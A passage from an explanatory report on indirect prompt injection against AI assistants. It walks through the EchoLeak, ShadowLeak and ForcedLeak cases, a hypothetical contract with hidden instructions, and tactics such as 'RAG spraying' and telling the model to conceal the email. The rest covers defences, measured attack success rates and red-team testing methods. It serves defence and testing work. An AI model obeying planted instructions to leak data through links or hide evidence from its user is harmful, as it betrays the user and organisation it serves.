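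*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The attacker sends an employee an email whose instructions read like a request to the recipient, which gets them past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Following the email's instructions, Copilot puts confidential information into the address of an image in its answer, as ChatGPT did in Bargury's demonstration. The employee's program automatically loads the image through a Microsoft service that its security rules allow. The attacker also instructs Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee sees at most a broken image.

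Reddy and Gujral describe this as requiring no user interaction. The employee doesn't have to open the email or click anything, but does have to ask Copilot a question for which the search selects the email. According to a news article on techwormom.pages.dev, Aim Labs dealt with this by "RAG spraying", which means sending one long email or several emails that cover many subjects the employee might ask about. A long email becomes many chunks, any of which may match the question. The public accounts don't give a retrieval rate, so it is unclear how often an email sent to a stranger's busy inbox would have worked.

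Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published the details on June 11. Microsoft knew of no customer who had been attacked this way. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw as critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10. That was Microsoft's own rating, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both ratings measure how serious a successful attack would be, not how often the search would select the email.

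Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a product in use. This overstates the case, since only researchers are known to have used it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, Copilot, in which a phishing email got it to search the inbox for sensitive information and hide it in a link. The user had to click the link, a step EchoLeak didn't require. Researchers found the earlier flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

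ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, hid instructions in an email sent to a Gmail account the user had connected. They told the agent to find private data in the inbox, put it in a web address and visit that address. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer might have found no trace on its own network. OpenAI fixed the problem in early August 2025, about two months after receiving the report, and again there were no known victims.

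Mail assistants also give attackers an easier path than similarity search. If a user asks for a summary of today's messages, the assistant reads all of them, so the attacker only has to send the email that day. The obstacles to poisoning a knowledge base, such as competing passages and rerankers, don't apply to such a request.

### Controlling access to the knowledge base

The most reliable defence is to limit who can add documents. An operator can keep reviews, tickets and other text from outsiders in a separate collection and search it only when a question calls for it. Someone asking about the refund policy would then get the policy, and a product manager could still search the reviews for complaints.

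Mailboxes need a different rule because they have to accept email from outsiders. Reddy and Gujral recommend that an assistant never combine outside emails with internal documents in the same context. Microsoft's fixes for EchoLeak reportedly included an option to keep Copilot from using external communications in some situations. Copilot may then miss relevant information, such as a customer's email about the project an employee is asking about. One compromise would be to let the assistant summarise outside mail in a separate context with no internal files, so a payload there could not expose confidential data.

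An assistant that can search only the folders needed for a task exposes less when an injection succeeds. This restriction would have reduced what an EchoLeak email could collect, though it does nothing to keep a planted document out of the results.

### Labelling sources

A system can record where each chunk came from and pass that on with the text. Ahmed and colleagues built a defence around this. Their software screens the user's input, then marks retrieved passages as having less authority than the operator's instructions, and finally checks the model's output. Together, the three measures cut the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%, while the best single measure they compared left it at 38.6%. The defence wrongly blocked 4.8% of harmless requests and typically added about 0.06 seconds. The tests included attacks typed in by the user as well as planted documents, so the figures aren't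 specific to knowledge bases.

Labels alone aren't enough, because Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage can outweigh its label. Labels also do little against false facts, which can work without any authority to give orders. Labels are more useful against false facts when the user can see them. If the assistant shows that a refund limit comes from "customer review, 3 March" and the employee notices, the employee has an obvious reason to check it.

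### Finding and removing planted documents

Filters that try to recognise planted text have done badly. A common one measures perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts a passage, on the theory that artificial text reads oddly. In Zhang, Xin and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, prompt injection by an attacker with access to the search model succeeded 97% of the time without the filter and 98% with it. Yang and colleagues found that their false paragraphs had a higher average perplexity than genuine ones, but the two overlapped so much that any cut-off would either miss many false paragraphs or remove a lot of real documents.

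TrustRAG, which looks for suspicious clusters among the retrieved passages and then resolves contradictions between them, did far better in the same benchmark. It cut the success rate of that prompt injection attack to 5% and that of CorruptRAG-AK from 88% to 4%. Newer attacks are more resistant. Yang and colleagues' strongest attack succeeded against TrustRAG 48.0% of the time, and Nie and colleagues' did so 69.02% of the time with GPT-4o. A method that looks for groups of similar texts can do little when the attacker plants only one. TrustRAG also raised the time per question from about 2 seconds to 10 in Yang and colleagues' setup, a delay many users would notice.

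Operators know what people ask, and these filters don't use that knowledge. Before accepting a document from outside, an operator could run the 200 most common questions and see whether any of the document's chunks would reach the top five. If a supplier's brochure ranks first for "how do I reset my password", a person should read it. The check takes little compute because it runs only the search and generates no answers, but it would miss a document aimed at a rare question.

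If someone finds a planted document, deleting the file may not be enough. Its chunks can stay in the search index until the software rebuilds it, and saved answers or summaries may still contain the document's claims. The operator has to remove all of these and then look for other documents from the same contributor, since PoisonedRAG and RAG spraying both rely on planting several texts. A log of the chunks used in each answer lets the operator find the people who received a false answer and correct it.

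## Defences that apply whichever route was used

Cleaning files, controlling templates, checking signatures and restricting what a search returns all help keep a payload out of the context. Some payloads will get in anyway, and it then matters much less whether they came from a CV or a web page. At that point a company can act only on the last two factors of the delivery chain, by making the model less likely to follow the payload and by limiting the damage if it does.

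### Training models to rank instructions

A developer can teach a model a ranking such as OpenAI's by training it on conversations in which instructions of different rank conflict and rewarding it for following the higher-ranked one. To prepare the model for indirect injection, the developer includes tool results with planted instructions in some of the conversations and rewards the model for carrying on with the user's task.

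Google DeepMind (2025) calls its version of this training "model hardening". An automated red team (software that searches for attacks that work) generated injections meant to get sensitive information out of Gemini. The company then trained Gemini to respond correctly to the user's original request in realistic scenarios containing these injections. It found that attacks succeeded less often and performance on normal tasks did not significantly change.

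SecurityWeek reported that one automated attack, which improves its wording by trial and error, succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in an email scenario and still succeeded 53.6% of the time against the hardened Gemini 2.5. Letting attackers adapt to the defences Google DeepMind had tried on Gemini 2.0 raised the attacks' success rate in 16 of 24 cases.

Training also can't settle every case, as Ye and colleagues' work on role labels and Howard's extra quiz question showed.

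### Marking and screening untrusted text

Marking makes it clearer to the model which text came from outside. The simplest method is to put tags around the text and tell the model that everything between them is data. An attacker can imitate tags, so some developers alter the outside text throughout, for example by putting an unusual character between the words, so that any fragment can be recognised as outside text. David C notes that Microsoft found such techniques make injection harder, and that even simple tags can help. He recommends marking as a way to lower the odds of an attack, and warns customers about any product whose seller promises to "stop" prompt injection.

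An application can also screen incoming text with a classifier, then remove a suspicious passage, refuse the request or warn the user. A classifier trained on many examples works better than a list of blocked phrases, because attackers can keep rewording a payload.

Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* describes a trade-off in the size of the classifier. A small classifier may miss a payload disguised as a puzzle or role-play that the larger main model can decode and follow. A classifier as capable as the main model would catch more but make every request slower and more expensive. Red Hat compares classifiers to web application firewalls, which are a useful safety net for known attacks but no substitute for a secure application.

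### How often current models follow injections

AI companies publish some of their test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 is the main source for the optimistic view. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios in which the model worked as a browser agent. The card also includes a more general test by Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026) took figures for coding tasks from the card for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.

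OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an attacking model that it trained through self-play. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the August 2026 results.

For *FrontierBreach*, an outside test, the security company PromptArmor added attacks to long office tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. It modelled the attacks on ones its researchers had found in real products. An attack counted as successful if it achieved a serious result, such as stealing data or installing ransomware.

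| Model | Test | Attempts or type of attacker | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, coding | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect injection | Trained attacking model | 3.77% |
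| Gemini 4 Carbon | PromptArmor, office tasks | Modelled on known attacks | 2.4% (±2.2) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | PromptArmor, office tasks | Modelled on known attacks | 4.3% (±2.9) |
| GPT-6 Astra | PromptArmor, office tasks | Modelled on known attacks | 7.6% (±3.8) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | PromptArmor, office tasks | Modelled on known attacks | 10.0% (±4.2) |
| Claude Opus 5 | PromptArmor, office tasks | Modelled on known attacks | 10.0% (±4.2) |
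| GPT-5.6 Sol | PromptArmor, office tasks | Modelled on known attacks | 33.3% (±6.7) |

The measured success rate of attacks depends at least as much on the test as on the model. Depending on the test, attacks succeeded 0%, 2.0% or 10.0% of the time against Opus 5, and 3.77% or 33.3% against GPT-5.6 Sol. PromptArmor's tasks are longer, and its attacks may be less familiar to the models. PromptArmor also sells protection against such attacks and advertises the high attack success rates it found, while Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in low ones. None of these figures is the probability that a company will suffer a breach, as TechRepublic points out about OpenAI's.

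PromptArmor's percentages are consistent with about 210 trials per model, so Carbon's 2.4% would be five successful attacks. Numbers this small are not enough to separate Carbon from Argon, or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (since succeeded by GPT-6.2 Astra) from Fable 5.2. Differences across the full set of models are much larger. Attacks succeeded 34.9% of the time across the 21 models in PromptArmor's original test, and 91.4% of the time against Grok 4.5.

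A score of zero also leaves some uncertainty. If Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a user might face, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes about 5% of the time. However, attackers will use whatever works best rather than choose at random.

Models resist direct injection much better than indirect injection. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Sol is 99.99% robust against direct attacks and 97.13% robust against indirect ones, which implies attack success rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. Indirect injection is probably harder to resist because the model has to use the information in a tool result while ignoring any instructions mixed in with it.

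### What repeated attempts add

The success rate for a single attempt can understate the risk, because an attacker can usually try again. In Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, as described by VentureBeat, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

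If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, attackers would have reached that level much sooner:

$$1 - (1 - 0.178)^{8} \approx 0.79$$

If every scenario had been equally easy to attack, eight attempts would have been enough. It took 200, so some scenarios must have been easy to attack while others resisted almost every attempt. A company that uses its agent in one of the easy settings is much more exposed than the average suggests.

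David C recommends logging a model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, and investigating failed calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack and the failures may reveal an early stage of it. Monitoring works less well for a product that anyone can buy, since the attacker can practise on a private account and send the victim only the version that works.

Newer models have mostly done better, though not on every measure. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that researchers found Claude Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. They complained that Anthropic disclosed this quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. On Gray Swan's test, however, where lower is better, Mythos 5 scored 2.6% and the older Opus 4.8 scored 5.5%.

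### Giving the model less authority

David C suggests thinking of a language model as a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program that can be tricked into using its authority for someone who has none. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable", so the design has to limit what a confused model can do.

The basic defence is least privilege, giving a program only the access its task requires. To judge the risk, David C suggests that designers imagine the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. By this test, the risk is low if the model can only look up train times but high if it can issue refunds.

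A model's access can also change during a task. One simple rule is that its privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. A stranger who emails a company can't search its files, so an assistant reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. David C likes this rule, which came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

The rule makes agents less useful, because people want an email assistant that can read a customer's message, look up the order and reply. According to The Record, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents."

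### Separating the reader from the actor

Splitting the work between two models recovers some of that usefulness. One model reads untrusted text but has no tools, while the other can use tools and plans its actions from the user's request alone, without ever seeing the untrusted text. Ordinary software passes values between them. David C credits Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, with one of the first major publications on preventing injection by design. David C also points to a later paper that compares architectures for different situations.

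Suppose a user asks an assistant to put a supplier's delivery date in the calendar. The acting model plans to get the date from the supplier's email and then create a calendar entry. The reading model extracts the date, and the software checks that the result is a date before using it. An injection in the email could produce the wrong date, but it couldn't make the assistant send a message because the plan has no such step.

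The protection depends on how much the reader can pass on. A date or a yes-or-no answer has little room for an attacker's instructions. A free-form summary can contain a new injection, and the acting model may give it more weight because it came from another agent. In Chang and colleagues' email tests, a malicious script ran far more often with several agents than with one. Dividing work among agents without restricting what they pass to each other can therefore make an attack more likely to succeed.

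This division doesn't work for some tasks. A user who asks an agent to follow the setup steps in a manual wants the manual to determine the actions, so the agent can't plan them before reading it.

### Blocking outbound data

An injection that steals data needs a way to send it out, such as the image addresses used in Bargury's demonstration and in EchoLeak. An application can refuse to load images from unfamiliar sites, remove suspicious links from answers, and restrict the addresses an agent can contact.

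These rules don't depend on the model recognising an attack, but they need careful maintenance. EchoLeak sent its data through a Microsoft service that was on the approved list. Any approved site that passes requests on to other sites, or that lets strangers read what others post, can leak data in the same way. The rules also block some legitimate images and links.

### Asking the user first

An application can ask the user to approve a risky action before carrying it out. Ordinary software should copy the real recipient, amount or command from the pending action into the approval request, because the payload can influence a description the model writes.

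People stop reading these requests if they see too many, a problem known as approval fatigue. If an assistant asks 40 times each working day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, the user would see a malicious request about once every 250 working days, or once a year. By then the user would have approved thousands of harmless ones, and few people would still be reading closely. Some users turn approvals off entirely, and NVIDIA's attack on Cursor relied on that setting.

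It is better to ask the user for approval rarely, and only for actions that are hard to reverse or that send something outside the organisation. Saving a draft needs no approval, but emailing it to a new address does. Undo buttons and short delays before sending can replace some of the remaining requests.

### Running the agent on an isolated machine

If an agent runs on a separate machine, as NVIDIA recommends, the operator can erase that machine after each task, so a malicious program doesn't survive into the next one. Isolation works well for testing unfamiliar code or converting a file, but badly for an assistant that manages someone's calendar and mail. That assistant needs the login details for the real accounts, and once it has them, an injection can misuse those accounts from an isolated machine as easily as from the user's own.

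### A contract summary with and without email

Suppose a manager uploads a supplier's contract and asks an assistant for a summary. The contract contains hidden instructions for the model to describe an unusual liability clause as standard, and to find the manager's emails about price and send them to the supplier. Assume that training, marking and classifiers have all failed and the model tries to follow both.

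If the assistant can only write text, it can't access the emails, so the theft fails. The injection can still make it write a misleading summary, and the manager may sign a bad contract as a result. Permission controls don't prevent this, so someone has to read the liability clause itself.

If the assistant can read and send email freely, both parts work, and the supplier's document has about as much control over the mailbox as the manager does.

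The manager may have a good reason to connect the two, such as sending the summary to Priya in the legal department. In a safer design, the software takes Priya's address from the manager's request before any model opens the contract. A model without tools writes the summary, and the software shows the manager the address and the full text before sending it.

| What the assistant can do | What the payload can achieve | What the manager gives up |
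|---|---|---|
| Write a summary | A misleading summary | Has to send the summary by hand |
| Send a summary to an address fixed in advance | A misleading summary that also reaches Priya | The assistant can't consult old emails or choose recipients |
| Read and send any email | A misleading summary, stolen emails and messages in the manager's name | Nothing |

In the second design, the summary could still contain text aimed at Priya's own assistant, much as Måløy's worm moved from one document to the next. The design also can't handle a request such as "send notice to whoever the contract says". For that, the address has to come from the contract, and the manager has to check it.

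### Google Workspace's layered design

Google combines most of these methods in Workspace, its set of office applications, where Gemini can read a user's emails and documents. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks*, from June 2025, lists five layers on top of the model's own training: injection classifiers, reminders to the model to stay on the user's task, removal of risky formatting and suspicious links, user confirmation, and notices to users about blocked attacks.

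An email like EchoLeak's would have to get past several of these defences. A classifier might remove the payload before Gemini used it. If the classifier missed it, Gemini's training and the reminders might keep Gemini from following the payload. If Gemini did put private data into a link, the software could delete the link from the answer.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google keeps the layers up to date. Google collects new attacks from human and automated red teams, outside researchers it pays for reports, and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it duplicates a known one, and assign it to someone. A program then generates variants of the attack. Google retrains its classifiers on some variants and holds back others for testing. It also revises the instructions for its model-based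 defences and trains Gemini on the new attacks.

Google can respond faster by changing the settings of its fixed rules than by retraining. One central system controls which tools Gemini may call, which it may combine and which links it may show. Staff can also use that system to block a specific pattern of text as a stopgap. This is reasonable for a known attack that needs stopping immediately, although David C distrusts this kind of phrase-blocking.

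Google tests a new defence by running simulated attacks against applications such as Gmail and Docs with the defence turned on and then off. Testing the whole product is more informative than testing the model alone. But Gavish gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how well the layers work. Testing on held-back variants of known attacks also can't show how Google's defences would handle a new kind of attack.

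Layers of defence miss some of the same attacks, because a payload worded like an ordinary business request is hard for both a classifier and a model to recognise. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks will therefore let through more than the one in 1,000 expected if their misses were independent. Link removal adds more protection than a second classifier would, since it works regardless of the payload's wording.

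### Whether better models will be enough

Few people involved claim that the problem will disappear. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have solved the browser version, but the same article cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Gavish writes that it isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on." People disagree mainly about how much access to give agents while some attacks still work.

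Those who trust in better models can point to attack success rates, which fell from 53.6% against Gemini 2.5 in 2025 to low single digits for the best models on several tests in 2026, though the tests differ. They can also argue that companies already accept similar risks by giving email accounts to employees, who sometimes fall for phishing. On this view, if a model makes fewer such mistakes than the person it assists, refusing to use it doesn't make the company safer.

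David C reaches the opposite conclusion about design. He would put most of the effort into fixed limits on what the system can do, because training only lowers the rate of successful attacks and an attacker can search for the ones that still work. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks the task may be a poor use for a language model.

The comparison with employees is also flawed because thousands of companies may use the same model. A payload that works on one copy will probably work on many others before the vendor fixes the model, while a phishing email has to work on each person separately.

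The acceptable success rate for attacks depends largely on how much harm each one does. If a company's agents read 10,000 hostile documents in a year, a success rate of 2.87% means 287 successful attacks, and 0.01% means one. A company might accept 287 slightly skewed summaries of market news, but even one large payment to a criminal could be unacceptable. The current figures support broad use of agents for low-harm tasks such as those summaries. For tasks such as payments, David C has the stronger argument, at least until models resist indirect attacks as well as they now resist direct ones and keep doing so against attackers who adapt.

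He also worries about timing. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them, and a decade of break-ins passed before safer defaults became normal. Those defaults didn't noticeably inconvenience users, but safer defaults for AI agents mean fewer permissions and more interruptions, so vendors will be under constant pressure to relax them.

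## How red teams choose and test a delivery route

Published attack success rates come from tests of other people's systems, so a company has to attack its own assistant to learn how exposed it is. It usually does this with a red team, a group authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses. No team can try every payload on every route, so it first has to choose which combinations to test.

### Who can write to each input

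The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes security guidance. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* tells testers to define their objectives and scope, study the system and identify likely threats before they attack anything. OWASP has also published a red-teaming manual with eight phases, which it lists on the project page *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*. According to NeuralTrust, a security company that contributed to the manual, the team sets rules of engagement at the start and later maps every point where someone can reach or influence the system.

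The agreed scope for a delivery test should name the accounts the team may use, the people it may contact and the result that counts as success. The scope should define success because getting an assistant to read planted text is a very different finding from getting it to pay a false invoice.

The chart should list everything that enters the model's context and everyone who can change it. Suppose a retailer's support assistant reads the refund policy, customers' tickets and scanned invoices. Three employees can edit the policy, but anyone can file a ticket and any supplier can send an invoice. The team should start with the tickets and invoices, even if the policy has more influence on the assistant's answers.

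Owners can easily miss such inputs when only staff log in to the system that stores them. Brodt and colleagues list ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, in which the payload came in through a web form for sales enquiries. In the same attack, an outsider could buy an expired web address for $5, while it was still on an approved list, and have customer records sent there. MITRE's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application*, an entry in its ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, mentions shared drives, help desks, and images from which software automatically extracts text.

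The team should also check how much of this an outsider could work out. MITRE's *Gather RAG-Indexed Targets* explains that attackers may learn which sources a system searches by reading its public documentation, or by questioning the system and noticing what it refers to.

The choice then depends on which attackers the company is worried about. An angry customer can file any number of tickets but can't edit the contract template. If the team poisons the template using an administrator's account, the test shows what a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password could do, and the team should report the result that way.

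### Comparing the routes

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Who must act | Reach | Persistence | Ease of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile upload | A way to send someone a file | The recipient uploads it | Usually one person per upload | Usually one conversation | Easy, unless the assistant saved a memory |
| Reused document | Permission to edit a document that others copy | An author reuses it and someone gives the result to a model | Everyone who copies it, and their readers | As long as any copy exists | Hard, because each copy needs cleaning |
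| Watering hole | A website, or an account on a public one | An agent opens the page | Every agent that opens it | Until the site's owner or a moderator deletes it | The victim can block the page but not delete it |
| Third-party add-on | A marketplace account, or control of an existing add-on | A user or developer installs it | Every installation | Until someone removes it, or longer if it changed the agent's memory | Easy to uninstall, harder to undo its changes |
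| Poisoned knowledge base | Permission to add a document, or just an email address if the collection is a mailbox | A user asks a question that retrieves it | Everyone who asks such a question | As long as it stays in the index | Moderate, because chunks and saved answers can outlast the file |

The routes with the widest reach inside a company tend to require access that few people have. Publishing a web page requires no special access, but the attacker can't make an agent open it.

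Persistence can also change during an attack. Brodt and colleagues distinguish payloads that a search must retrieve, such as one in a stored email, from payloads in an assistant's saved memory, which enter every later conversation. A single upload can therefore have a lasting effect if its payload gets the assistant to save a memory. The team should test for this in a new conversation after deleting the file.

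Past incidents are a weak guide to which route attackers will use. Of the 36 incidents and studies in Brodt and colleagues' table, eight used only a web page to deliver the injection and one used only an uploaded document. The difference probably reflects what is easy to demonstrate, since a researcher can put up a web page without help but needs other people to test whether they would upload a file.

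### Testing one link at a time

If a complete attack fails, the team may not know whether the payload never reached the model or the model ignored it. Testing each link of the delivery chain separately is more informative. OWASP's GenAI Red Teaming Guide (2025), republished at breached.company, makes a related distinction between evaluating the model and evaluating its implementation.

To test placement, the team submits a harmless text containing a unique nonsense word from an account like the attacker's and checks that it arrives. The team then searches for that word in a log of exactly what the model received. To test whether the model follows the payload, the team inserts the payload into the context by hand, in the product's format, and repeats the user's request many times. Finally, the team attempts the resulting action from a test account to see whether a permission, a filter or a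 colleague stops it.

The best link to test first is one that is cheap to test and likely to fail. For a knowledge base, that is the search. In Chang and colleagues' tests, for example, a plain instruction never reached the top five results. Suppose an attacker can certainly plant a document, the model would follow its payload 80% of the time and the action would take effect 90% of the time, but the search never retrieves it. Then

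$$P(\text{success}) = 1 \times 0 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0$$

If the system never retrieves the poisoned document, the attack fails whether the system has 500 users or 500,000, and a more persuasive payload wouldn't help. The team should still ask many realistic questions before it treats the retrieval rate as zero.

McHugh recommends changing one component of an attack at a time while keeping its aim fixed. For instance, a team might move the same payload from an email to a support ticket. If it also rewrote the payload, it couldn't tell which change affected the result.

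The team still has to test the whole chain, because links can behave differently when combined. Suppose the separate tests imply a 2% success rate, but the complete attack fails 300 times in a row. If the true rate were 2%, that would happen only about 0.2% of the time, so the team has probably measured some link under the wrong conditions, such as a much shorter context than the real product uses.

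Other weaknesses appear only when components work together. McHugh describes an authorised test of a multi-agent account-management system. A prompt injection caused one agent to pass a malicious database command to a tool. He points out that a detector for chat text and a detector for database attacks would each miss half of this attack.

### A file sent to 500 people

The following figures are invented. A company sends the same hostile file to 500 employees. Each employee uploads it with a probability of 0.3, extraction keeps the payload with a probability of 0.9, the model follows it with a probability of 0.05, and the action takes effect with a probability of 0.5. For each employee, the probability of success is

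$$0.3 \times 0.9 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.00675$$

or about one in 148. If the 500 outcomes are independent, the probability of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00675)^{500} \approx 0.97$$

and the average number of successes is about 3.4. A model that ignores the payload 95% of the time therefore gives the company little protection against a file that reaches this many people.

But the outcomes aren't independent, because everyone has the same file and many people use the same model. Suppose instead that the 0.05 is the probability that this payload works on this model at all. If it works for one employee it works for all of them, and otherwise it works for nobody. The probability of at least one success is then

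$$0.05 \times \left[1 - (1 - 0.3 \times 0.9 \times 0.5)^{500}\right] \approx 0.05$$

The average is still 3.4 successes, but there is a 95% chance that the attack fails against everyone and a 5% chance that it succeeds against about 68 people. Most real cases will fall between this and full independence, so the 97% is too high.

If every employee uses the same product, extraction can work for all of them or none of them too. Uploads can also depend on each other, because an employee who notices something odd may warn the rest.

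The team can estimate how much the model contributes to this by running several payloads many times each. If one payload nearly always works and the others never do, the all-or-nothing calculation is more accurate. The report to the company should then give the likely size of an incident as well as its probability.

### Starting from an assumed injection

Delivery tests are slow, and some teams skip them. NVIDIA recommends "assume prompt injection", an approach in which designers and assessors assume an attacker can control the model's output and therefore everything the software does with it. A tester can write a hostile tool call by hand, as if the model had produced it, and see what the software allows. In the example of the 500 employees, this means measuring only the last probability, 0.5, and setting the others to 1.

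A less drastic version puts the payload in the context by hand and lets the model respond, as Gray Swan did with its replayed agent runs. That skips delivery but still measures how often the model follows the payload.

When a company is deciding what to let an agent do, it gets a better answer by assuming that an injection has succeeded. If a hostile tool call can't reach the payment system, that stays true when the vendor changes the model or an attacker finds a new route. This approach also suits harms the company couldn't accept even once. OWASP gives similar advice in its 2026 list of the top ten risks for language model applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP recommends assuming that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and limiting what the model can do and what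 its outputs can reach.

The test result is misleading if someone reads it as a probability. It is the same for a payload in a public support ticket as for one in a template that only two people can edit, so it can't help a company decide which to protect first. It also doesn't account for a filter that removes payloads before they reach the model.

It can also make a system look safer than it is. A tester who examines only tool calls will miss a slanted summary, because an agent can produce one without calling a tool. The choice of test account also matters, because an agent may have much more access when the finance director uses it than when a trainee does. To choose the account, the team has to know who would plausibly receive the carrier, so it still has to answer part of the delivery question.

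### How many trials are enough

Models can respond differently to the same input, so a single run proves little. Even a long series of failures leaves some room for doubt. If the true success rate is $p$, the probability of $n$ independent failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

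because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no successes in 100 trials, the true rate could still be about 3%.

That can be a serious risk when many people receive the file. In the example of the 500 employees, suppose the model followed the payload in none of 100 trials. If its true rate were 3% instead of 5%, the probability of at least one success would still be 87%, assuming independence. To bring the upper estimate of that probability below 5% by testing the model alone, the team would need nearly 4,000 trials without a success.

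Results with a few successes are uncertain too. If the model followed the payload in 5 of 100 trials, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1.6% to 11%. The probability of at least one success among the 500 employees could then be from 67% to more than 99%, even if the other three figures were exact. McHugh recommends recording a range of expected success rates for each attack instead of marking it a success or failure.

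The trials also have to be independent. If each of ten payloads gives the same result every time, running each one ten times produces only ten independent results, not 100. If none of the ten succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%. (The rule of three gives 30% because it is less accurate for small numbers.) Even thousands of trials only measure the kinds of payload the team tried, and a real attacker may have a better one.

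Software can easily repeat the model's part of the test. NVIDIA offers a scanner called garak that tests for known prompt injection problems. In May 2026, MITRE (2026) described playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. The supporting code lets a team choose the model, so the team could rerun the same scenario after an upgrade. The human part is harder to repeat, because employees who have seen one test file may treat the next one differently.

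### Where the frameworks place delivery

Teams often label their findings with a shared framework so that others can compare them. The main frameworks divide up delivery differently, so the label may depend on the framework when, for example, a company adds a customer's support ticket containing a payload to its knowledge base and a search later retrieves it.

| Framework | How it treats delivery | How it would classify the ticket |
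|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Separate techniques, mostly by where the attacker puts the text | Prompt infiltration, RAG poisoning and prompt injection |
| OWASP Top 10 (2026) | Part of several ranked risks | Prompt injection, perhaps also vector and embedding weaknesses |
| Promptware kill chain (2026) | Part of Initial Access, which ends when the text enters the context | Initial Access, with persistence that depends on retrieval |
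| Component model (August 2026) | Direct or indirect, with separate fields for channel and persistence | Indirect delivery through RAG, persisting in the document collection |

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) gives the most detail about routes. It has a Drive-by Compromise technique for web pages that a user or agent visits, and others for poisoned RAG data and altered agent settings. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers documents placed where an agent's tool will fetch them. These categories overlap, so a team can't count its attacks by adding up ATLAS labels. For example, an email like EchoLeak's could count as both prompt infiltration and RAG poisoning.

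ATLAS also labels each technique by how well established it is. Drive-by compromise, RAG poisoning and prompt infiltration are all "demonstrated", one step below "realized", the label for techniques used in real attacks. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of ATLAS, lists prompt injection in general as realized. The labels describe the available evidence, so a team can't use them to estimate how often each route works.

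Brodt and colleagues' kill chain divides an attack into seven stages, from Initial Access to the attacker's final objective. Initial Access starts when the attacker sets out to plant the injected text and ends when that text is in the model's context, even if the model then ignores it. The stage therefore combines placement and retrieval, which a team should test separately.

PromptRiskDB lists the ATLAS technique for prompt injection under Execution, prompt infiltration under both Initial Access and Persistence, and RAG poisoning under Persistence. These placements differ less than the labels suggest, because MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* describes injection as a possible way to gain initial access. Two teams could still file the same attack under different stages, depending on whether they focus on planting the prompt, storing it or the model's response.

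The two frameworks also define reconnaissance differently. In ATLAS, an attacker does it beforehand, for example by finding out which documents a chatbot searches. Brodt and colleagues use the word for what a payload does after it enters the context, such as getting the model to reveal which tools it has. A team that maps a company's inputs is doing reconnaissance only in ATLAS's sense.

McHugh's component model describes a single attack rather than a sequence of events. Two of its seven components, the delivery vector and the return channel (how results get back to the attacker), belong to the environment. The other five make up the attack text and its cover. Delivery is either direct or indirect, so a hostile CV and a poisoned web page get the same value. The separate channel field can distinguish them, although his open-ended list has no entry for uploaded files. The model is useful for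 comparing tests that change one component, but it has no field for the person who decides to upload the file.

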